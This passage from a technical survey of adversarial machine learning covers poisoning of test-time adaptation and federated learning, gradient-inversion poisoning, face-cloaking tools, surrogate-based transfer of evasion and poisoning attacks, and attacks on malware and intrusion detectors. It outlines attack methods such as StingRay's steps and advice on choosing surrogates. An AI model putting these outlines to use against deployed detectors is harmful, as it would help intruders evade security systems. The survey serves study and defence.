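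Adaptation usually changes two parts of the model. The first is *batch normalisation*, which rescales each internal feature by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of inputs. Suppose a batch has nine inputs with an average feature value of 0, and one of them has a value of 1. The model answers "stop sign" if the rescaled value is positive. If the attacker adds a tenth input with a value of 20, the batch mean rises to 2. The input with a value of 1 is now below the mean, so the model no longer recognises the stop sign, although nobody has altered that input or any trained weight. The second part is a subset of the weights, which the system updates with, for example, a gradient step that makes its predictions more confident.

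Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, wrote the attack as a bilevel problem:

minimise L(w\*, s) over the malicious inputs, where s is the batch's means and variances and w\* minimises the adaptation loss on the batch

L is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. Most adaptation methods take only one small step on each batch, so Wu and colleagues treat w\* as equal to the current weights, which removes the inner optimisation. The statistics s still depend on the malicious inputs, but they have an explicit formula, so PGD can use the gradient through it. They report that this single-level version did at least as well as the bilevel one. The attacker also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses, but the attack fails on models without batch normalisation because they have no such statistics.

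The attack is still poisoning because it changes the victim's model, even though the shortcut makes the calculation look like evasion by holding the weights constant. A change to the weights carries over to later batches, but a change to the batch statistics lasts only for the current batch, because the model recalculates them for the next one.

The table shows how often the attack made the model give one chosen input a chosen wrong label. Each batch held 200 inputs, and each range covers six adaptation methods. The datasets are versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with simulated corruptions.

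| Malicious inputs per batch | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | not given | 58–81% |
| 10 | 23–26% | 93–99% |
| 20 | 46–55% | 100% |
| 40 | 83–93% | not given |

In these tests, the attacker knew the model's current parameters, could see everyone else's inputs in the batch and could submit any valid image. Limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 raised the number of malicious inputs needed for near-certain success on ImageNet-C from roughly 16 to 32. The best simple defence mixed the batch statistics with fixed ones from training. When an adversarially trained model gave the fixed statistics 60 per cent of the weight, attacks with 20 malicious inputs succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time.

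*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such assumptions exaggerate the danger, since users of a cloud service can see neither its current weights nor each other's inputs. The paper's attacker trains a surrogate model on the service's answers to the attacker's own queries. The attacker also can't measure the loss on other users' inputs, so the attack measures it on the poisons and requires their internal features to have the same distribution as those of clean images. If the distributions match, a high loss on the poisons should mean a high loss on other users' inputs too. Because the attacker measures success on the poisons, the problem again has a single level, this time with a constraint.

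Under these rules, Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted to use only the attacker's own images, raised the average error of seven methods on CIFAR-10-C from 18.28 to only 20.05 per cent. Su and colleagues' stronger version raised it to 36.25 per cent, but the effect varied widely between methods. The error of TENT, a simple method that makes predictions more confident, rose from 19.72 to 73.86 per cent, while that of CoTTA, which averages its weights over time, rose only from 16.46 to 17.54 per cent. Adaptation methods therefore differ too much to be judged safe or unsafe as a group. Rejecting uncertain inputs and adding data augmentation lowered TENT's error under the same attack from 73.86 to 20.05 per cent.

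Class-targeted PGD poisons, which ruin ordinary training when they replace the whole training set, did almost no harm to the adapting model. They raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C to 19.21 per cent, but on CIFAR-100-C the error fell from 37.77 to 32.99 per cent. This may be because the model adapts without labels. The poisons work by pairing the features of one class with the label of another, but an adapting model trains on its own predictions, so it is not forced to learn the false pairing.

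*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan et al., 2025) extended this kind of attack to *federated learning*, in which many participants improve a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant adapts the model to its own inputs and sends the change to a server, which averages the changes. The attacker wants other participants' models to make errors after the averaging and their next round of adaptation, so an exact inner problem would have to include everyone's updates.

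Iftee and colleagues replace it with a forecast of the next shared model. If a weight has recently risen by an average of 0.3 per round and the attacker estimates their own contribution at 0.1, they expect the others to contribute 0.2 next round. The attacker adds the effect of the planned poisons to that forecast and uses PGD to improve the poisons against the adjusted forecast. Iftee and colleagues report substantial losses for honest participants on corrupted image benchmarks, even though the attacker sees only the shared model and their own data.

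### Gradients in place of data

In many distributed systems, participants send gradients to a server, and a malicious participant can send any vector. Suppose nine honest participants each send a gradient of 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −19. The average is −1, so the server takes a step of the intended size in the opposite direction.

An attack that supplies harmful gradients directly during training is a form of model poisoning, which the NIST taxonomy includes but a definition of poisoning based on data leaves out. It isn't evasion, because the parameters are still being fitted, but it doesn't change any training points either. The difference between model poisoning and data poisoning would matter little if training data could always produce the same harmful gradients. Earlier work showed an equivalence of this kind for convex losses, but the losses of deep networks aren't convex.

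Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how far poisoned training images can reproduce the effect of harmful gradients on neural networks. Their attacker chooses a harmful gradient, then searches for images whose own gradient is as close to it as possible. The search adapts *gradient inversion*, a privacy attack that reconstructs someone's training data from the gradient they sent. In the privacy attack, real data produced the gradient, so an exact solution must exist, but the poisoning attack may have none. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, while a gradient has one entry for every model parameter, so most gradients can't come from any image.

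The experiments used three harmful gradients. One reverses the average step, and another is perpendicular to the useful direction, so that training stalls. The third, called *Little is Enough*, shifts each entry of the average clean gradient by a fixed number of standard deviations. If the clean gradients for a parameter average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, shifting the average down by 1.5 standard deviations gives 0.2, a value an honest participant might well have sent.

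The attacker knew the current weights and the training procedure, had separate data from the same source, and could add new poisons to every batch, though without seeing the clean images in it. Every poison had to be a valid image. When the attacker sent gradients directly, a 1 per cent share of each batch reduced a convolutional network to about 10 per cent accuracy, the level of guessing, with all three methods. Results with images were much more mixed:

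- With plain gradient descent, Little is Enough at 1 per cent made training diverge in three of four runs. The other two methods slowed it slightly at most.
- With *Multi-Krum*, which averages only the gradients that lie closest to the others, Little is Enough caused severe damage at 5 per cent. The filter accepted 91 per cent of its poisons at that level and almost none of those made with the other methods.
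- With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, no attack made the network useless. At a 20 per cent share, its best validation accuracy fell from 67.1 to about 62 per cent, and it took 17 to 34 passes through the data to get there instead of 4.

Attacks on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, were far less successful and needed more poisons. Early stopping also limited the damage.

The 1 per cent figure refers to each batch, so an attacker who makes new poisons throughout the 50 passes used in the experiment could supply about half as many different images as the clean training set contains. Recomputing the poisons also makes the problem easier, since the attacker has to predict only the next training step and can correct mistakes afterwards. The hypergradient is for attackers who must choose their poisons before training starts. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their result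 as the first complete availability attack on a neural network through data. Class-targeted PGD had already reduced a network's accuracy to below guessing, but only by altering the entire training set. Their attack was new because it poisoned only a small share of each batch.

### Altered face photographs

Fawkes and LowKey are tools that people use to slightly alter photographs of themselves before posting them online. The changes are meant to stop a company that collects the photographs from recognising the same people in unaltered pictures later. The person in the photograph is therefore the "attacker", and the company is the defender.

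The same altered photograph can play three roles. If somebody submits it to a trained recogniser for identification, it is an evasion attack. If a company trains a classifier on it, it is poisoning, and *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* reports that training on such photographs cut recognition of the protected people to 8 per cent. Large recognition systems often use it in a third way, as a stored reference, without training on it. They use a fixed network to turn each collected photograph into a list of numbers, store the lists, and identify a new picture by finding the stored list closest to its own.

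An attack on such a system is better classed as poisoning, because the stored lists determine the system's answers to later pictures and so act as its parameters. A literal reading of the test would rule out poisoning, since no weights change. But the attack isn't evasion either, because the altered photograph isn't the one that the system gets wrong.

Suppose each list has one number. Ann's real photographs are near 2 and Bob's are near 8. If the system has only altered photographs of Ann, and these come out at 12, a new picture of her at 2 is closer to Bob's photographs than to her altered ones, so the system identifies her as Bob. It would identify her correctly if it also had one unaltered photograph of her at 2, or if a new network put her altered photographs back near 2.

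Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, found both weaknesses in practice. They used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities and, for each of 20 people in turn, altered all the stored photographs of that person. Against a standard network, the tools raised the error rate for these people from 8 per cent to between 55 and 77 per cent. They then ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained the network to recognise both the original and altered versions. The network's error rate for protected people fell to the same level as for everyone else. A separate detector identified altered photographs with 99.8 per cent precision and recall.

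A company could also just wait for a better network. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against every network tested except the one it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 worked on several others but failed against MagFace and a version of OpenAI's CLIP fine-tuned on faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not CLIP. Switching tools didn't restore protection. When half of a person's photographs carried the old Fawkes alteration and half the new one, a network that the new version alone fooled every time had an error rate of only 6 per cent.

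These tests support the argument about future models only indirectly, because MagFace and CLIP both appeared before the April 2021 version of Fawkes. They were newer than the networks it was built against, but not newer than the tool itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument more directly on ImageNet. They made adversarial examples against a group of networks available in 2015, and found that the examples fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

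Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly argue that people who alter their photographs are at a disadvantage because they have to move first. In evasion, the attacker can adapt to a model the defender has already committed to, but here a company that has copied an altered photograph can try every later model on the same file. A better tool protects only new photographs, and the company can still match people against the old ones. The researchers add that most people already have unaltered photographs online, which even a perfect tool couldn't protect, and conclude that people need legislation instead. The experiments date from 2021 and used tidy photographs with only one protected person at a time, but the order of moves would be the same in a larger system.

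### Whether two classes are enough

Two classes are enough if we apply the test to each change separately and define "parameters" to include anything the system estimates or stores from the data. Batch statistics and stored face photographs then count as parameters, so neither test-time adaptation nor face alteration needs its own class. The term "test-time" refers only to when an input arrives, and the model may still learn from that input.

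Attacks that depend on changing both the training data and the test input need a third, joint class. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) separates "training-only" attacks, which work on unaltered test inputs, from attacks that also need a change at test time. The distinction matters in practice because, according to Pang and colleagues' measurements, testing a model against each kind of change alone can badly underestimate their combined effect. Harmful gradients act during training, like poisoning, but the attacker alters a message instead of data, so they belong outside a division of attacks on data unless the attacker turns them back into training points.

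## One framework tested on digits, Android malware and faces

Most of the experiments so far tested either evasion or poisoning, so their results can't be used to compare the two. Demontis and colleagues used one procedure for both to find out when an attack computed on a surrogate model also works on the target. The procedure takes projected gradient steps, using the input gradient for evasion and the hypergradient for poisoning.

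### The four experiments

| Data | Attack | Training examples | Limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 8 and 9 | Evasion | 5,900 | l2 change of up to 5 |
| DREBIN Android apps | Evasion | 30,000 | Up to 30 added features |
| MNIST digits 8 and 9 | Poisoning | 500 | Up to 20% of the training set |
| Photographs of six celebrities | Poisoning | 300 | Up to 20% of the training set |

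DREBIN is a public collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a suspicious web address. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million features. The attacker could add features to a malicious app but not remove any, so that the malware would still work. They measured the attack's success as the share of 1,000 malicious apps that the detector missed when it was set to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of legitimate apps.

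In the poisoning experiments on digits, a 20 per cent share meant that 125 of the 625 training points were poisons. The face classifier had to tell one celebrity from five others in photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of pictures from the internet.

The models were linear SVMs, SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, logistic regression and linear ridge classifiers. The evasion tests also included small neural networks. Demontis and colleagues trained a weakly regularised and a strongly regularised version of each type.

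In the transfer tests, the attacker knew which features the target used but not its training data or model type, and trained a surrogate on separate data from the same source.

### Three measures of transfer

If the loss is roughly linear, an l2 attack computed on a surrogate raises the target's loss by about

ε × (length of the target's input gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients)

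Suppose the target's gradient is (0, 5), the surrogate's is (0.6, 0.8) and ε is 0.1. An attacker who knew the target would raise its loss by 0.5. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.8, so an attack computed from the surrogate raises the target's loss by 0.4, regardless of the length of the surrogate's gradient.

The size of the target's input gradient therefore predicts how vulnerable the target is, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across different types of model. On the digits, the weakly regularised logistic model had the largest gradients, but the weakly regularised SVM and ridge classifier made more errors under attack.

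*Gradient alignment*, the cosine in the formula, predicts how much of the white-box damage survives the transfer.

The formula leaves out the shape of the loss further away, so Demontis and colleagues add the *variability of the loss*, which is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data. For example, the loss is fairly stable if three training runs give 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, but highly variable if they give 0, 1 and 4. High variability predicts poor transfer because a peak that the attack finds on one surrogate may not exist on the target.

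The same three measures apply to poisoning, with the validation loss in place of the loss on the altered input and the hypergradient in place of the input gradient.

Alignment predicted transfer much better for evasion than for poisoning. Demontis and colleagues compared alignment with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack. The correlation was 0.91 for evasion on digits and 0.69 on malware, but only 0.31 in both poisoning experiments. Squaring these figures suggests that alignment accounts for about 83, 48 and 10 per cent of the variation. An attacker can't measure alignment directly without the target's gradients.

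### Regularisation and vulnerability

When the attacker knew the target, strongly regularised models withstood both attacks better than weakly regularised models of the same type. On digits, evasion with an l2 change of 1 raised the linear SVM's error to 96 per cent with weak regularisation and 19 per cent with strong regularisation. It raised the RBF SVM's error to 17 and 10 per cent, respectively. On malware, when five features were added, 98 per cent of malicious apps evaded the weakly regularised linear SVM and 27 per cent evaded the strongly regularised one.

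Strong regularisation protected less against poisoning as the attacker added more points. When poisoning points made up 5 per cent of the digits, logistic regression had an error of 24 per cent with weak regularisation and 9 per cent with strong. When they made up 20 per cent, the errors were 31 and 28 per cent.

At the highest level of poisoning, the white-box attack left the strongly regularised linear SVM with an error of only 9 per cent, but poisons that Demontis and colleagues computed on a strongly regularised logistic surrogate raised the same SVM's error to 26 per cent. An attacker with full knowledge of the SVM should have been able to do at least as much damage, so the white-box attack had evidently stopped at a poor local maximum. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better one. A white-box result is therefore not always an upper limit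 on the damage, even when the attack uses the correct hypergradient.

### Choosing a surrogate

The table shows error rates on digits, in per cent, when the surrogate was the same type of model as the target but was trained on different data. "Weak" and "strong" refer to regularisation. The evasion results are for an l2 change of 2, and the poisoning results are for a poisoning fraction of 20 per cent. All the targets had error rates of 5 per cent or less without an attack.

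| Target | Evasion, weak surrogate | Evasion, strong surrogate | Poisoning, weak surrogate | Poisoning, strong surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak | 27 | 80 | 29 | 10 |
| Linear SVM, strong | 11 | 70 | 6 | 9 |
| Logistic, weak | 40 | 66 | 32 | 37 |
| Logistic, strong | 37 | 64 | 8 | 26 |
| Ridge, weak | 46 | 89 | 30 | 34 |
| Ridge, strong | 27 | 81 | 25 | 30 |
| RBF SVM, weak | 48 | 58 | 42 | 10 |
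| RBF SVM, strong | 38 | 53 | 4 | 13 |

For evasion, the strongly regularised surrogate worked better than the weakly regularised one against every target, so copying the target's settings could weaken the attack. A white-box attack fooled the weakly regularised linear SVM on every digit, but an attack built on a surrogate with identical settings produced an error of only 27 per cent. A weakly regularised model can fit chance patterns in its training sample, and an attack that exploits those patterns may not work on a model trained on another sample.

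Neural networks and the malware detectors followed the same pattern. With 30 added features, attacks crafted on a strongly regularised linear SVM evaded the detectors 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 43 per cent for attacks crafted on a weakly regularised one.

The attacker didn't need much data either. On the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the available data caused an average error of about 50 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for surrogates trained on all of it.

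These attacks used their whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. An attack that stops at the surrogate's decision boundary might give different results, because strongly regularised models take larger changes to fool. For one digit in the paper, the smallest change that worked was 0.45 for the weakly regularised linear SVM and 1.7 for the strongly regularised one.

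For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues recommend a surrogate regularised about as strongly as the target. This was the better choice in six of the eight cases in the table. Always using the strongly regularised surrogate was also better in six, but it fell much further behind in the other two. Against the weakly regularised RBF SVM, for example, it produced an error of 10 per cent, while the matching surrogate produced 42 per cent. In the two cases where the matching surrogate did worse, it produced an error only four or five percentage points lower than the alternative.

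Matching did slightly better elsewhere. It was better for seven of the eight targets when poisons made up 10 per cent of the digits, and for seven of eight in the face experiment at 20 per cent. Averaged over all targets, neither kind of surrogate was significantly better on faces. Demontis and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference to the small training sets, though one would also expect it if the best surrogate depends on the target.

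They attribute the difference between the two attacks to the stability of the attacker's objective. For poisoning, the objective changes little between training samples for most classifiers, so a smooth surrogate helps less and alignment matters more. Alignment tends to be better when the two models have similar regularisation. But alignment correlates only weakly with poisoning success, which suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

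The shape of the poisons may also matter. Poisons made on strongly regularised models had large, visible changes, and a flexible target may be able to fit such unusual points without changing its other predictions. When poisons made up 20 per cent of the training data, the ones from the strongly regularised logistic surrogate left the neural networks with errors of 3 to 5 per cent, about the same as without poisoning. Poisons from the weakly regularised linear SVM raised the errors to between 10 and 12 per cent. The networks were more vulnerable on faces, where the errors of two fully connected networks rose from 16 and 17 per cent to as much as 34 per cent.

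An attacker who wants to match the target's regularisation has to find out what it is, but an evasion attacker can use a strongly regularised surrogate without knowing any of the target's settings.

### Random forests

Demontis and colleagues used random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, only as targets. On the digits, the forests were among the easiest models to fool with small changes. With an l2 change of 1, attacks computed on each of the surrogates gave the forests error rates of 42 to 54 per cent, while the neural networks' error rates were no more than about a third, even when the attacker knew their parameters.

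Demontis and colleagues found that some of the trees' thresholds were very close to 0, the value for black. One tree labelled a digit "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and "9" otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven grey levels out of 255, which changed the label from "9" to "8". An l2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through the tree.

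The error rates stayed close to 50 per cent when the permitted change doubled from 1 to 2, possibly because a black pixel can become slightly brighter but not darker. The attack could then turn most 9s into 8s but few 8s into 9s. The published error rates aren't broken down by digit, so they can't confirm this.

On malware, the random forests were the hardest models to fool. With 30 added features, they missed no more than 15 per cent of malicious apps, compared with 5 per cent before the attack. A tree's answer for one app depends only on the features along a single path. If a path tests 20 of the 5,000 features, 30 features picked at random would include at least one of them about 11 per cent of the time. The attack doesn't pick at random, but it chooses features that matter to the surrogate, and it has to change the answers of many trees to change the forest's majority vote.

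However, the two tests differ in the type of feature as well as the number changed. DREBIN's features are either absent or present, so a tree can't have a threshold just above a feature's usual value that a tiny change would cross. Running a sparse attack on the digits would show how much of the difference comes from the norm and how much from the data.

Poisoning samples computed on other models raised the random forests' error on digits from 5 per cent to at most 6 per cent. On faces, they raised it from 21 or 22 per cent to as much as 31 per cent.

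### Limits of the comparison

Demontis and colleagues optimised poisons only on linear models and RBF SVMs. They used neural networks only as targets in the poisoning tests, because they considered efficient availability attacks on such networks an open problem. The advice to match regularisation may therefore not hold for attacks such as gradient cancelling that compute poisons on a deep network.

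The digits were also the only data on which they tested both attacks. Even then, the evasion models were trained on nearly 12 times as much data as the poisoning models, and the "strong" regularisation setting for the logistic and ridge classifiers differed between the two experiments. The contrast between the best surrogates for evasion and poisoning is consistent, but it comes from experiments run under different conditions.

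All the tasks had only two classes, and the attacker always knew the target's features. That assumption is more realistic for images, where the features are pixels, than for commercial malware detectors, whose developers may keep some features secret.

### The FAIL study

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, studied attackers who don't know all the features. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by the *features* they know, the learning *algorithm* they use for the surrogate, the training *instances* they have, and their *leverage* (the features they can change).

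They tested evasion on one application, an MNIST classifier attacked with JSMA, the saliency-map attack. They tested poisoning on four: a CIFAR-10 image classifier, a malware detector trained on DREBIN, a system that uses tweets to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, and a predictor of data breaches. The poisoning attack, *StingRay*, tries to change the model's answer for one target that the attacker can't alter:

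1. Pick a training example that is close to the target but already has the label the attacker wants.
2. Change some of its features to resemble the target's.
3. Discard it if it would do too much damage to other predictions.
4. Repeat until the attacker's surrogate misclassifies the target or the number of poisons reaches a limit.

For malware, StingRay copies ten features from the target into each harmless app, without using a gradient. To check whether these apps would keep their "benign" label, Suciu and colleagues built real app files and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many virus scanners. Of the altered apps whose originals still passed as benign, 89 per cent also passed.

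For images, StingRay uses a modified JSMA. It keeps the search that changes a limited number of pixels, but replaces the saliency score with the gradient of the distance between the poison and the target in a hidden layer of the network. This is close to a sparse version of feature collision. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded for 70 of 100 targets and needed 16 poisons on average.

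This is some evidence that sparse changes can make effective poisons, but not that JSMA's saliency score is good at finding those changes. The setting also favoured the attacker, because the victim updated an already trained network on batches in which poisons could make up an eighth, a half or all of the images, and Suciu and colleagues used whichever share worked best.

They then weakened the attacker in different ways. The table shows the percentage of all attempted attacks that would have succeeded against the victim. For these tests, they left out the third step of StingRay.

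| What the attacker lacks | JSMA evasion, MNIST | StingRay, CIFAR-10 | StingRay, malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 74 | 50 |
| Knowledge of some features | 3–7 | 67–74 | 5–13 |
| The exact algorithm or architecture | 10–20 | 68–72 | 42–48 |
| Part of the victim's training set | 18 | 76 | 27 |
| The victim's training set, but with similar data | 18–19 | 68–74 | 24–39 |
| Control over some features | 4–80 | 72–79 | 13–32 |

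(On malware, the lower figures in the last row are for attackers who also had less training data.)

Hiding features from the attacker reduced transfer to the malware detector the most. An attacker who knew 60 per cent of the features succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. Suciu and colleagues also tested JSMA on digits, hiding a border 3 or 6 pixels wide around each digit while the attacker trained the surrogate and made the attack. This cut JSMA's success rate from 80 per cent to 7 per cent or less. Demontis and colleagues' transfer rates may therefore be much too high for a system that keeps some features secret.

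Poisoning had much higher transfer rates than evasion in the image experiments, but the two attacks ran on different datasets and networks, and JSMA's early stopping may also have lowered its transfer rates. StingRay's results on malware show that poisoning doesn't always transfer well.

A mismatch in regularisation may also mislead an attacker about which attacks will work. In the malware tests, when the surrogate had stronger regularisation than the victim, 48 per cent of StingRay's attacks would have succeeded, but the actual success rate was 35 per cent if the attacker launched only those that worked on the surrogate. When the attacker had full knowledge, both figures were 50 per cent. Suciu and colleagues were testing targeted poisoning, unlike Demontis and colleagues, so this result doesn't directly test the advice to match regularisation.

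The other two applications show the effect of leverage. StingRay succeeded against the exploit predictor only 6 per cent of the time, because the attacker could post tweets but couldn't change entries in public vulnerability databases. Its success rate against the breach predictor was 63 per cent in one scenario and 5 per cent in another, where the attacker controlled fewer features. The breach predictor was a random forest, so random forests' resistance to Demontis and colleagues' poisons doesn't extend to every poisoning attack.

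### Evidence from newer models

More recent studies of evasion broadly support the idea that attacks crafted on smoother surrogates transfer better, but add exceptions. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, lists gradient similarity and a smooth loss among the proposed causes of transfer, and describes work with mildly adversarial training that confirmed the role of both. But it notes conflicting results on whether adversarial examples in flatter regions of the loss transfer better.

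*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) tested a related property, a model's preference for simple patterns. It adjusted this preference in versions of CLIP, an image model, and used them as surrogates for FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 images. The surrogates with the strongest preference produced the most effective transfer attacks. One intermediate setting did not follow this trend, which according to the paper may mean that attacks from a more robust surrogate sometimes transfer less well.

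Adversarial training also smooths a model's response to small input changes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates produce examples that fool a wider range of models than ordinary surrogates do. It attributes this to attacks on adversarially trained models targeting general image features, whereas attacks on ordinary models tend to exploit details specific to one network. An ordinary surrogate can still work well if it is closely related to the target, as DenseNet-121 is to DenseNet-201, because the two learn very similar features. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't count on finding such a surrogate.

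*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) seems to disagree, concluding that a surrogate's robustness isn't a significant factor in the success of its attacks. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and picked one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. Correlations between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack.

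The two findings are compatible because the first comes from comparing defended surrogates with ordinary ones, and the second from comparing surrogates that all have some defence. Adding some defence to an ordinary model might help transfer, while further robustness adds little. Ten surrogates are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a correlation of 0.5 among ten models could easily arise by chance.

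How researchers measure transfer may matter as much as the attack they use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined the common test in which every pixel may change by up to 16/255 and any wrong answer counts. It found that choosing a different surrogate was enough to produce high success rates, and warned that this test can overestimate how well attacks transfer. A new attack that beats older ones only because it uses a better surrogate would look like a better attack method. The paper's stricter tests require the model to predict a chosen wrong class, and one of them also lowers the pixel limit to 4/255.

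## Comparisons on network traffic, text and graphs

A pixel can take almost any shade, so most small changes to an image produce another valid image. Traffic records, graphs and sentences consist largely of categories, counts, links and words, so a small numerical change to them often produces something that can't exist. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, argue that norms are therefore a poor way to limit attacks on such data. They list the changes an attacker can make, assign each a cost, and search for the sequence with the lowest total cost that changes the model's classification. For a detector of automated Twitter accounts, one change might be an extra reply to someone's tweets. Their method still uses norms to guide the search, because the size of the smallest continuous change that would fool the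 model gives a lower bound on the remaining cost.

### Traffic records

A machine-learning intrusion detector usually receives a record that summarizes each connection, with features such as its duration, the number of bytes sent and the protocol. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) lists three limits on how an attacker can change this record. Some features can take only fixed values, such as 0 or 1. Others depend on each other. For example, a record can contain TCP flags only if its protocol is TCP, a common internet protocol. Attackers don't control some features, such as the time a signal takes to travel to another computer and back.

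Pacheco and Sun (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Comparative Study on Contemporary Intrusion Detection Datasets*, ran FGSM, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack on two traffic datasets without enforcing these limits. UNSW-NB15 has ten classes, one for normal traffic and nine for types of attack. Bot-IoT has five classes and includes traffic from simulated services for internet-connected devices. To turn categories into numbers, Pacheco and Sun used *one-hot encoding*, which gives each possible value its own feature. For the protocol, a TCP record might contain (1, 0, 0) and a UDP record (0, 1, 0). The encoded data had 206 features for UNSW-NB15 and 65 for Bot-IoT, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

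They computed the attacks on a small neural network with full knowledge of its parameters, then gave the same altered records to three other models. The paper calls the result a "poisoned" test set, but the models had finished training, so this is evasion. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | UNSW-NB15: JSMA | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | Bot-IoT: JSMA | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
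|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (attacked directly) | 34 | 33 | 51 | 46–51 | 53 | 47 |
| Linear SVM or similar | 35 | 44 | 37 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 40 | 46 | 51 | 51 | 34 |
| Random forest | 1 | 30 | 32 | 13 | 52 | 39 |

On UNSW-NB15, the network's accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 38 under JSMA, 39 under FGSM and 21 under Carlini–Wagner. On Bot-IoT, it fell from 90 per cent to 37 under FGSM and 43 under Carlini–Wagner. The JSMA figures for Bot-IoT are inconsistent. The paper reports a fall from 94 to 48 per cent but describes it as a 51 per cent drop, and the starting accuracy for the other two attacks is 90 per cent.

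JSMA did about as much damage as FGSM to the UNSW-NB15 network but changed far fewer features, an average of 22 per record (11 per cent) against 162 (78 per cent). Carlini–Wagner changed 65 per cent. The difference between JSMA and FGSM was smaller on Bot-IoT, where JSMA changed 43 per cent of the features and FGSM 52 per cent. JSMA's advantage therefore depends on the data and the model as well as the method.

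The sparse changes also transferred badly to random forests, as they had on Android malware. On UNSW-NB15, JSMA lowered the forest's accuracy by one point, while FGSM lowered it by 30, probably partly because JSMA stops changing an input once the attacked model misclassifies it. The forest lost more accuracy on Bot-IoT, where JSMA changed a larger share of the features.

FGSM was by far the fastest attack. On UNSW-NB15 it took 5 seconds, compared with nearly 10 minutes for JSMA and 51 minutes for Carlini–Wagner. On Bot-IoT the times were 33 seconds, 16 minutes and over two hours.

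The ranking changes with the measure of success. Pacheco and Sun also calculated the AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate one class from the rest, in this case normal traffic from attacks. JSMA lowered AUC the most on both datasets, by an average of 24 and 33 points. On Bot-IoT, FGSM lowered the accuracy of the three other models by more than 50 points but their AUC by only one or two. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from one type of attack being misclassified as another, which is of little use to an intruder who wants malicious traffic to pass as normal.

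### All features or 6 per cent of them

Many comparisons of FGSM and JSMA repeat a contrast from Rigaki and Elragal's 2017 study, in which FGSM changed every feature and JSMA changed about 6 per cent of them. The study used NSL-KDD, a dataset whose traffic dates from 1998. The contrast concerns only the number of features changed. Haroon (2022), in *Adversarial Training Against Adversarial Attacks for Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, points out that Rigaki and Elragal reported the effect on classifiers for JSMA alone, so their study can't show which attack does more damage.

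Wang's *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries* compares the damage done by different attacks on NSL-KDD. According to Haroon, the neural network's accuracy was 40.78 per cent under untargeted FGSM, 41.03 under DeepFool, 50.66 under targeted FGSM, 52.41 under JSMA and 64.8 under Carlini–Wagner. Targeted FGSM and JSMA were again close together. Carlini–Wagner was the weakest attack here but the strongest on Pacheco and Sun's UNSW-NB15 network, so the choice of dataset and settings seems to matter at least as much as the choice of attack. Second-hand accounts of Wang's results also disagree, since untargeted FGSM is the most effective attack in Haroon's figures, while Pacheco and Sun name targeted FGSM.

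Haroon ran FGSM and JSMA on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and the more recent CICIDS2017, and reports that the classifiers' accuracy fell by about 25 to 30 per cent on average. Adding examples of one attack to the training data helped the classifiers resist that attack, but the other attack still lowered their accuracy. Haroon calls this adversarial training, but made the examples on a separate neural network instead of recomputing them against each classifier as it trained.

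### Records that match no real traffic

FGSM with a limit of 0.1 might change the protocol features of a TCP record from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). JSMA might change only one feature, but by the full amount, producing (1, 1, 0), which would mean the connection used TCP and UDP at once. A real intruder could not produce either record, because each connection uses exactly one protocol.

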